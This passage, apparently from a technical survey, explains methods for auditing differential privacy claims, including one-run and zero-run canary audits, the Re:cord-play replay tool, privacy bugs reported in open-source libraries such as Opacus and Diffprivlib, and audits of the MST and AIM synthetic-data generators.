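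Two more toy mechanisms, also with infinite ε, defeat the audit, though neither involves interference. "Name and Shame" publishes one randomly chosen record. The auditor learns the result of one coin flip for certain and nothing about the others, and one correct guess is very weak evidence. "All or Nothing" publishes the whole dataset with probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. If p is 1 per cent, the expected success rate is only 50.5 per cent, because a single run will most likely reveal nothing. Repeated runs would eventually expose both mechanisms.

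Keinan and colleagues also worked out exactly when one run is enough to audit pure privacy. As the number of canaries grows, the lower bound can approach the true ε if and only if the number of canaries with a privacy loss close to ε grows without limit. Each canary's loss is calculated from the output that actually occurred, for someone who doesn't know the other canaries' coin flips. Mechanisms that randomize each record separately always meet this condition, but releasing a single count does not.

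DP-SGD lies between these cases. It adds up gradients, but a model has many coordinates, so canaries in separate coordinates don't interfere. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) therefore requires at least as many independent sources of noise as canaries, which for Gaussian noise means at least as many coordinates. Keinan and colleagues found that putting several canaries in each coordinate can still raise the lower bound on ε. They simulated DP-SGD with 1,000 coordinates, 100 steps and a proved ε of 2, and had the auditor make 100 guesses. The average lower bound was 0.49 with one canary per coordinate and 0.62 with eight.

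Putting eight canaries in each coordinate lets the auditor choose the best guesses from 8,000 canaries instead of 1,000, but for each guess, the other seven canaries in the coordinate add variation to the noise. If each canary contributes 1 when it is included, this added variation has a standard deviation of 1.3. Beyond a certain number of canaries per coordinate, the harm outweighs the benefit.

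To reduce that harm, Keinan and colleagues reveal each coin's true value to the auditor after it guesses, so it can use that value in later guesses. The proof for pure privacy already conditions on the earlier coins, so the bound still holds. In a simplified one-step version of DP-SGD, the ordinary audit got worse with more than five canaries per coordinate, while this adaptive audit kept improving.

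### Using more than the number of right guesses

The original theorem must hold for every mechanism with the claimed ε and δ, including contrived ones. *Auditing f-differential privacy in one run* (Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, 2025) instead tests a whole trade-off curve, such as that of a Gaussian mechanism.

Their argument compares neighbouring counts of correct guesses. Suppose k guesses are correct. If the coin for one of those canaries had landed the other way and training had produced the same model, that guess would have been wrong, leaving k − 1 correct. The two cases differ in one record, so the curve limits how much more likely k correct guesses can be than k − 1. Applying this limit to every pair of neighbouring counts bounds the probability of a very high count, without accounting for δ separately.

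Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, stop guessing altogether. Reducing each score to "in" or "out" throws away how high or low it was. In a white-box audit, a canary's score is a sum over thousands of steps, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately Gaussian. With T steps, a sampling rate of q, noise of standard deviation σ and gradients clipped to length 1, the score divided by √T has these distributions:

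- for canaries left out, mean 0 and variance σ²;
- for canaries included, mean q·√T and variance σ² + q(1 − q).

In one of their settings, T is 2,500, q is 0.0819 and σ is 2.62. The two groups of scores then centre on 0 and 4.1, each with a standard deviation of about 2.6. The auditor estimates the means and standard deviations from the canaries, finds the values compatible with the data at 95 per cent confidence, and reports the lowest ε that any of them implies.

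Agrawal and colleagues compared the three methods on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries. They corrected the two older methods for trying several thresholds. They also planted three errors in the training code, each of which raised the true ε above the claimed value of 8.

| Training code | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
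| Noise set for half the actual clipping length | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many steps as the proof assumes | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Twice the sampling rate that the proof assumes | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

With bounds above 8, the Gaussian method caught all three errors, the trade-off method caught two, and the original method caught none. The Gaussian method also gave tighter bounds with 100 canaries than the other two did with nearly 2,500.

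The higher bounds depend on assumptions about the mechanism. Even with 5,000 canaries and no wrong guesses, counting alone could show an ε of at most 7.4, so every refutation in the table relies on the assumed shape of a curve or distribution. The Gaussian assumption looks sound for correct DP-SGD. Agrawal and colleagues estimate its error at about a thousandth of δ, and the scores of left-out canaries matched their predictions except in the extreme tails, where data were sparse. They argue that common errors like the three they planted change the means and variances but not the shape. An error that changed the shape could make the bound too high or too low. The method also needs white-box access, so it doesn't help an auditor who sees only the finished model.

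### Auditing without any training run

A one-run audit still needs the developer's cooperation, because someone has to insert the canaries before training. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) audits a model that already exists. Instead of canaries, it uses records known to be in the training data (*members*) and records known not to be (*non-members*). For a language model, old Wikipedia pages could serve as members, and pages written after training as non-members.

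If coin flips don't decide which examples are included in training, the members and non-members may differ for reasons unrelated to the model. Suppose the members are books published before 2020 and the non-members are books published after 2023. Anyone can tell them apart by vocabulary and topic, even if the model is a constant that does not depend on its training data. An ordinary one-run audit would attribute this to leakage from the model and reject a true claim of ε = 0.

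Cebere and colleagues compare this to medical research, where researchers can attribute an effect to a drug in a randomized trial but have to adjust for differences between patients in an observational study. They borrow the usual tool for that adjustment, the *propensity score*, which here is the probability π that a record is a member, given only the record. If a fair coin decides membership, π is always 0.5. The auditor estimates π by training a separate classifier that never sees the audited model.

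The coin flips guaranteed that membership was random and independent of everything else. The following assumptions take their place:

- The auditor knows for certain which records are members.
- The records and their membership labels are independent draws from fixed distributions.
- The two sets overlap, meaning that hardly any record has a propensity score close to 0 or 1.
- The estimated scores do not understate how easy the records are to tell apart.

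One way to correct the audit is to assume that every record has the worst propensity score. If all scores lie between 0.2 and 0.8, the records alone can contribute up to ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, to the log odds. An auditor who wants to show that the model's ε exceeds 1 must then find an apparent ε above 2.39. This correction is valid but stricter than it needs to be for most records, since their scores may be near 0.5.

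The other correction treats each record separately. If the claim is ε = 1 and a record has a propensity score of 0.8, the prior odds of membership are 4 to 1. The model may multiply those odds by at most e, so a guess can be correct with a probability of up to 91.6 per cent. With a fair coin, the limit would be 73.1 per cent. The auditor therefore keeps a correct guess on this record with probability 0.731/0.916, or 0.80, and otherwise discards it. The number of correct guesses that remain then has the same kind of limit as in a one-run audit. In the version for trade-off curves, the auditor has to discard more, and keeps a correct guess on this record only a quarter of the time.

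Cebere and colleagues tried the second correction on a small GPT-2 language model trained on Wikipedia text. Their non-members were passages generated by another GPT-2 model. They measured leakage by μ, the parameter of a Gaussian trade-off curve, and repeated the analysis with six propensity estimators.

| Passes through the training data | Lower bound on μ, corrected | Lower bound on μ, uncorrected |
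|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.17 to 0.21 | 0.73 |
| 75 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 1.40 |
| 150 | 0.67 to 0.76 | 1.86 |

The uncorrected values count differences between real and generated text as leakage, so they are not valid bounds. The corrected values rise as the model overfits, and the choice of estimator matters less than the amount of training. The confidence level is only approximate. Nobody can verify the propensity scores, but a critic can refute them by building a classifier that separates the two sets better than would be possible if the scores were correct, so Cebere and colleagues recommend publishing them.

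The correction cannot make up for poorly chosen data. Cebere and colleagues compared Enron emails, which are part of a well-known training collection, with a separate collection of spam. Classifiers separated the two almost perfectly without using the audited model, so the corrected lower bound was zero. High-quality synthetic photographs had nearly the same problem, because classifiers could detect traces of the image generator.

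Records that are too similar cause the opposite error. A collection of wildlife photographs, for example, contains bursts of almost identical frames of the same animal. If one frame is a member and the next is a non-member, a model that has memorized the first will respond similarly to the second, and the audit may find no leakage. A developer who knows in advance which records the auditor will use as non-members can produce the same result by training on them or on close copies.

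## Re:cord-play: testing a pipeline from the inside

An audit of outputs can refute a privacy claim without showing the developer which line of code to fix. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb, Desfontaines, Bellet and Fitzsimons propose Re:cord-play, a test that inspects the inside of a program while it runs. They call it *gray-box* because it needs access to the code around the noise-adding steps but can treat the steps themselves as black boxes.

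Re:cord-play was developed for pipelines, which are programs that chain many steps together. A pipeline might clip the data, add noise to a count, use the noisy count to choose the next query, and then add noise again. A black-box audit of a pipeline can take an impractical number of runs. The auditor also has to design an attack on the whole chain, which takes expertise, tuning and computing power.

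The Re:cord-play paper argues that most privacy bugs are ordinary programming mistakes outside the noise-adding steps. For example, a program might calculate the sensitivity for clipped data but use the unclipped data. Finding such a mistake doesn't require statistics.

### Two runs with the same noisy outputs

Re:cord-play runs the pipeline once on D and once on a neighbouring dataset D′:

1. During the run on D, it records every call to a noise-adding step, including the type of mechanism, its settings, its input and output, and the state of the random number generator.
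2. During the run on D′, it checks that the same calls occur in the same order with the same settings, and notes the new inputs. Instead of drawing new noise, it returns the outputs recorded on D and restores the random number generator to its recorded state.
3. Afterwards, it measures the distance between the two inputs to each step and compares it with the sensitivity that the program declared.

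If each run drew fresh noise, the noisy count might be 7 on D and 9 on D′, which could legitimately lead to different next queries. When both runs continue from the same noisy outputs, any remaining difference in the order or settings of the steps must come from the private data. DP-Finder reuses the noise rather than the noisy outputs, so its outputs still differ when the true answers differ. Restoring the random number generator keeps other random choices, such as the selection of training batches, from differing by chance.

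These checks follow from the way privacy losses add up. If the noisy outputs are y₁, …, yₖ, the probability of the whole sequence on D is

Pr[y₁] · Pr[y₂ given y₁] · … · Pr[yₖ given y₁, …, yₖ₋₁].

Suppose that, given the same earlier outputs, each step has the same settings on both datasets and its inputs differ by no more than the declared sensitivity. If step i uses a correct mechanism with privacy parameter εᵢ, its factor in the product changes by at most e^εᵢ between the datasets, so the whole product changes by a factor of at most e^(ε₁ + … + εₖ). Anything the program computes from the noisy outputs alone adds no privacy loss. One replay checks these conditions for one pair of datasets and one sequence of outputs.

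### A clipping bound taken from the data

Suppose a pipeline releases a sum with a claimed ε of 1. It clips every value to the range from 0 to some bound, declares that bound as the sensitivity, and adds Laplace noise with the bound as its scale. The programmer sets the bound to the largest value in the data. D contains 1, 2 and 3, and D′ contains the same values plus 100.

On D, the bound is 3 and the sum is 6; on D′, they are 100 and 106. This breaks the claim badly, since an output above 50 has probability 0.71 on D′ and only about two in ten million on D. The replay stops at the noise-adding step because the noise scale has changed from 3 to 100. In the public code, ObliviousAI's *dp-recorder*, the developer can also add an equality check on the bound, so that the replay stops where the mistake occurs.

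| Version of the program | Bound on D and D′ | Sum on D and D′ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound taken from the data | 3 and 100 | 6 and 106 | Fails because the settings differ |
| Bound fixed at 10, clipping forgotten | 10 and 10 | 6 and 106 | Fails because the sums differ by 100 |
| Bound fixed at 10, data clipped | 10 and 10 | 6 and 16 | Passes |

Re:cord-play's advantage over counting outputs is greatest when the violation is small. If the extra value in D′ is 3.1 instead of 100, the bound rises only from 3 to 3.1. Even with a well-chosen event, a black-box auditor would need nearly 40,000 runs on each dataset for the excess over the claim to reach three times the sampling error. Re:cord-play still needs only one run on each. But if the extra value is 2, the bound stays at 3 and the sums differ by only 2, so the faulty program passes.

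### Components that need their own audit

These checks assume that the noise-adding steps work correctly. If a step is custom or untested, an extension called Re:cord-play-sample can run it alone many times on each of its two recorded inputs, so slow preprocessing doesn't have to run again. Erb and Fitzsimons say in *Research post* that a few thousand samples are enough for a step as simple as the Laplace mechanism.

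The tool combines the results for the separate steps using *privacy loss distributions*. An output's privacy loss is the log of the ratio of its probability on D to that on D′, and the distribution shows how likely each loss is when the mechanism runs on D. For example, suppose the correct noisy count (ε = 0.5) reports only whether its output is below 1. On D, "below" has probability 0.5 and a loss of 0.5, while "not below" has probability 0.5 and a loss of −0.33.

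The losses of independent steps add up. Two such reports have a total loss of 1 with probability 1/4, 0.17 with probability 1/2, and −0.66 with probability 1/4. For a total loss L, the smallest δ that holds in this direction at a given ε is the average of

max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L)).

Adding the ε values of ten such reports gives a guarantee of ε = 5. Using the privacy loss distribution instead gives ε = 4 with δ of about 0.002.

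An appendix to *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* explains how to estimate the distribution for an unknown mechanism. The tool trains a classifier to tell the two sets of samples apart and uses its error rates at different thresholds to estimate the trade-off curve f. It then calculates

δ(ε) = 1 − min over α of (e^ε·α + f(α))

for many values of ε and builds a privacy loss distribution that implies values of δ at least that high. It can combine this distribution with the exact ones for trusted steps.

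The resulting ε is an estimate, not a confidence bound. A poor classifier makes it too low, the conservative rounding makes it too high, and sampling error can cause an error in either direction. The team's code example estimates ε at δ = 10^−6 from 100,000 samples, which will probably contain no outcome that rare.

### Thirteen reported violations in twelve libraries

The team tested 12 open-source Python libraries on small made-up tables, typically with about 200 records and two columns. They created neighbouring tables by removing, copying or adding records, some with extreme values or values outside the range of the others. The audits took a few days in total.

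They report 13 violations. This table groups the faults they describe by cause.

| Cause | Faults | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Declared sensitivity too small | 3 | SmartNoise SDK, Diffprivlib (linear regression), Private-PGM |
| Wrong noise or wrong accounting | 3 | Synthcity, MOSTLY AI, SmartNoise SQL |
| Private data used outside the noise-adding steps | 7 | Synthcity, Diffprivlib (logistic regression), MOSTLY AI (two), dpmm (two), Opacus |

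The total includes the SmartNoise SQL fault, which doesn't weaken anyone's privacy. A missing logarithm makes one accounting formula give far too large a value, so the software uses a more cautious formula instead and overstates the privacy loss. But there may be more bugs, because the team stopped testing each implementation after finding the first. They found no violations in JAX-Privacy, PipelineDP, OpenDP's versions of two synthetic-data generators, or Google's clustering algorithm.

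The fault in the linear regression of Diffprivlib, IBM's library, looks like a copying error. The program adds noise to the sum of each feature's squared values. One person can change that sum by the square of the feature's largest possible size, so the code should compare the feature's lower and upper limits, but it uses the lower limit twice. For a feature that ranges from −1 to 100, the declared sensitivity is therefore 1 instead of 10,000. The library splits ε equally among the noisy sums, and a model with three features and one target has ten of them. With a total ε of 1, this sum should use 0.1 but can use as much as 1,000. If the lower limit is 0, the declared sensitivity is also 0, so the program adds no noise to the sum.

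Synthcity has two faults in its version of PrivBayes, an algorithm that builds a network of links between columns and uses it to generate synthetic data. It picks links using the exponential mechanism, which chooses at random but favours options with high scores, so the choice reveals little about any one person. The program then drops the chosen link if its exact score is no higher than a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and one person's record changes the score from 0.099 to 0.101. Whenever the mechanism picks that link, the program keeps it on one dataset and drops it on the other. The second fault is that the formula for the noise scale contains the number of columns minus a setting K, so the noise disappears if K equals the number of columns.

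The fault in Opacus, Meta's library for DP-SGD, is subtler. DP-SGD divides the noisy sum of gradients by the expected batch size. Opacus calculates that size from the actual number of training examples, which is private if neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a person. With batches of 100, the calculation rounds down to 99 for a dataset of 999 examples and gives 100 for one of 1,000, so the noise is 1 per cent wider for the smaller dataset.

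An attacker couldn't see this in a single noise value, but a model with a million parameters has a million of them per step, enough to measure the width to within about 0.07 per cent. If all the gradients are zero, a case the guarantee has to cover, one training step reveals which dataset Opacus used.

The Re:cord-play team describes this as a violation for small datasets, but *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that the guarantee weakens as the number of parameters grows and can be significantly weaker than claimed even for large datasets. The paper also audits four published training methods, three of which rely on Opacus, and measures more leakage in each than the usual analysis allows. Most earlier audits could not have found this fault because they tested the training step without the division.

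### Which bugs did maintainers fix?

The Opacus bug was still unfixed when the Re:cord-play paper appeared, more than two years after Cebere reported it on the project's GitHub page. Wang and colleagues found the rounded-down batch size in the 1.5 releases, up to version 1.5.4.

It is unclear whether the other maintainers fixed theirs. The team notified them, gave them 60 days to make repairs before publishing the details, and promised to add information about the fixes, but the published paper contains none. Erb and Fitzsimons report that the maintainers of several libraries have agreed to include the new tests in their routine checks. In reply to an earlier critique on the blog *Ted is writing things*, Diffprivlib's maintainers had said they never intended the library for production use as it stands.

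Routine checks would have helped with the fault in Private-PGM, which affects the JAM algorithm. JAM's original research code declared the correct sensitivity of 4, and the error appeared when the code moved into the library.

Many libraries also mishandled infinite values and NaN, the value computers use for "not a number". Every ordinary comparison with NaN is false, so NaN can pass through a clipping step unchanged and appear in the output. Of the six libraries the team tested for this, only Google's handled these values correctly throughout.

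### What the replay can miss

Re:cord-play needs a cooperative developer to mark the noise-adding steps and decide which other values must not depend on the data. If nobody marks such a value and it doesn't affect a later recorded step, the tool won't detect that it has changed. The tool also has to control the random number generator, which is impossible with most hardware sources of randomness and difficult in programs that run on many machines at once.

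A clean result covers only the dataset pairs tried and the parts of the code that ran. If the noise triggers a faulty branch once in 10,000 runs, a single recording will almost certainly miss it. The accounting can also overestimate the privacy loss. When two steps use data from separate groups of people, their losses shouldn't be added together, but the tool can't detect this from its list of calls.

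A warning from Re:cord-play shows that a program departs from the structure its privacy proof relies on but, unlike a counterexample from StatDP, doesn't necessarily show how much an outsider can learn. In MOSTLY AI, for example, exact private data determine whether the program runs a certain noisy calculation. This leaks information only if an outsider can tell whether the calculation ran.

### Measuring the leakage of MST and AIM

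*Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM* (Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych, 2026) measured how much an attacker can learn from two widely used synthetic-data generators. Both generators count how often values and combinations of values occur, add Gaussian noise to the counts, and generate artificial records that match the noisy counts.

In the main attack, the attacker had hybrid access, which meant seeing both the synthetic records and the generator's internal noisy counts. D contained ten identical records of three zeros, and D′ had an additional record of three ones. Ganev and colleagues trained 5,000 models on each dataset and used separate models to train a classifier, choose its threshold and test it.

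Ganev and colleagues set ε to 1 and δ to 0.01. For these values, the generators add enough noise to guarantee μ = 0.45, where μ is the parameter of a Gaussian trade-off curve. They measured a lower bound on μ of about 0.43. Earlier audits had found no leakage at ε = 1, which they attribute to unstable methods of choosing the threshold. They also obtained about 0.43 in a black-box test that used only the synthetic records, when the generators counted pairs of values.

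These numbers are close partly due to luck. Even the best attack at μ = 0.45 is wrong 41 per cent of the time when its two error rates are equal. With about 2,000 test models per dataset, the sampling error in μ is roughly 0.04, so a lower bound would usually fall further below the true value. The bound is also Bayesian: it holds with 90 per cent probability and doesn't guarantee the usual false-alarm rate.

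The audit covers a simplified version of the generators. Normally, both use part of the privacy budget to choose which combinations to count, but Ganev and colleagues fixed that choice in advance and used the whole budget for the counts. The bound therefore supports the noise calculation, but the audit doesn't test the selection step.

Ganev and colleagues used dpmm, a library that Ganev helped write, and described it as having no known privacy violations. Re:cord-play had found one in dpmm's version of AIM. If the user doesn't specify the possible values for each column, dpmm takes them from the data. On the datasets in this audit, each column would then have one possible value for D and two for D′, so the number of counts alone would reveal which dataset was used. A measured μ of only 0.43 implies that Ganev and colleagues specified the values in advance, so their result doesn't apply to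 users who leave that setting blank.
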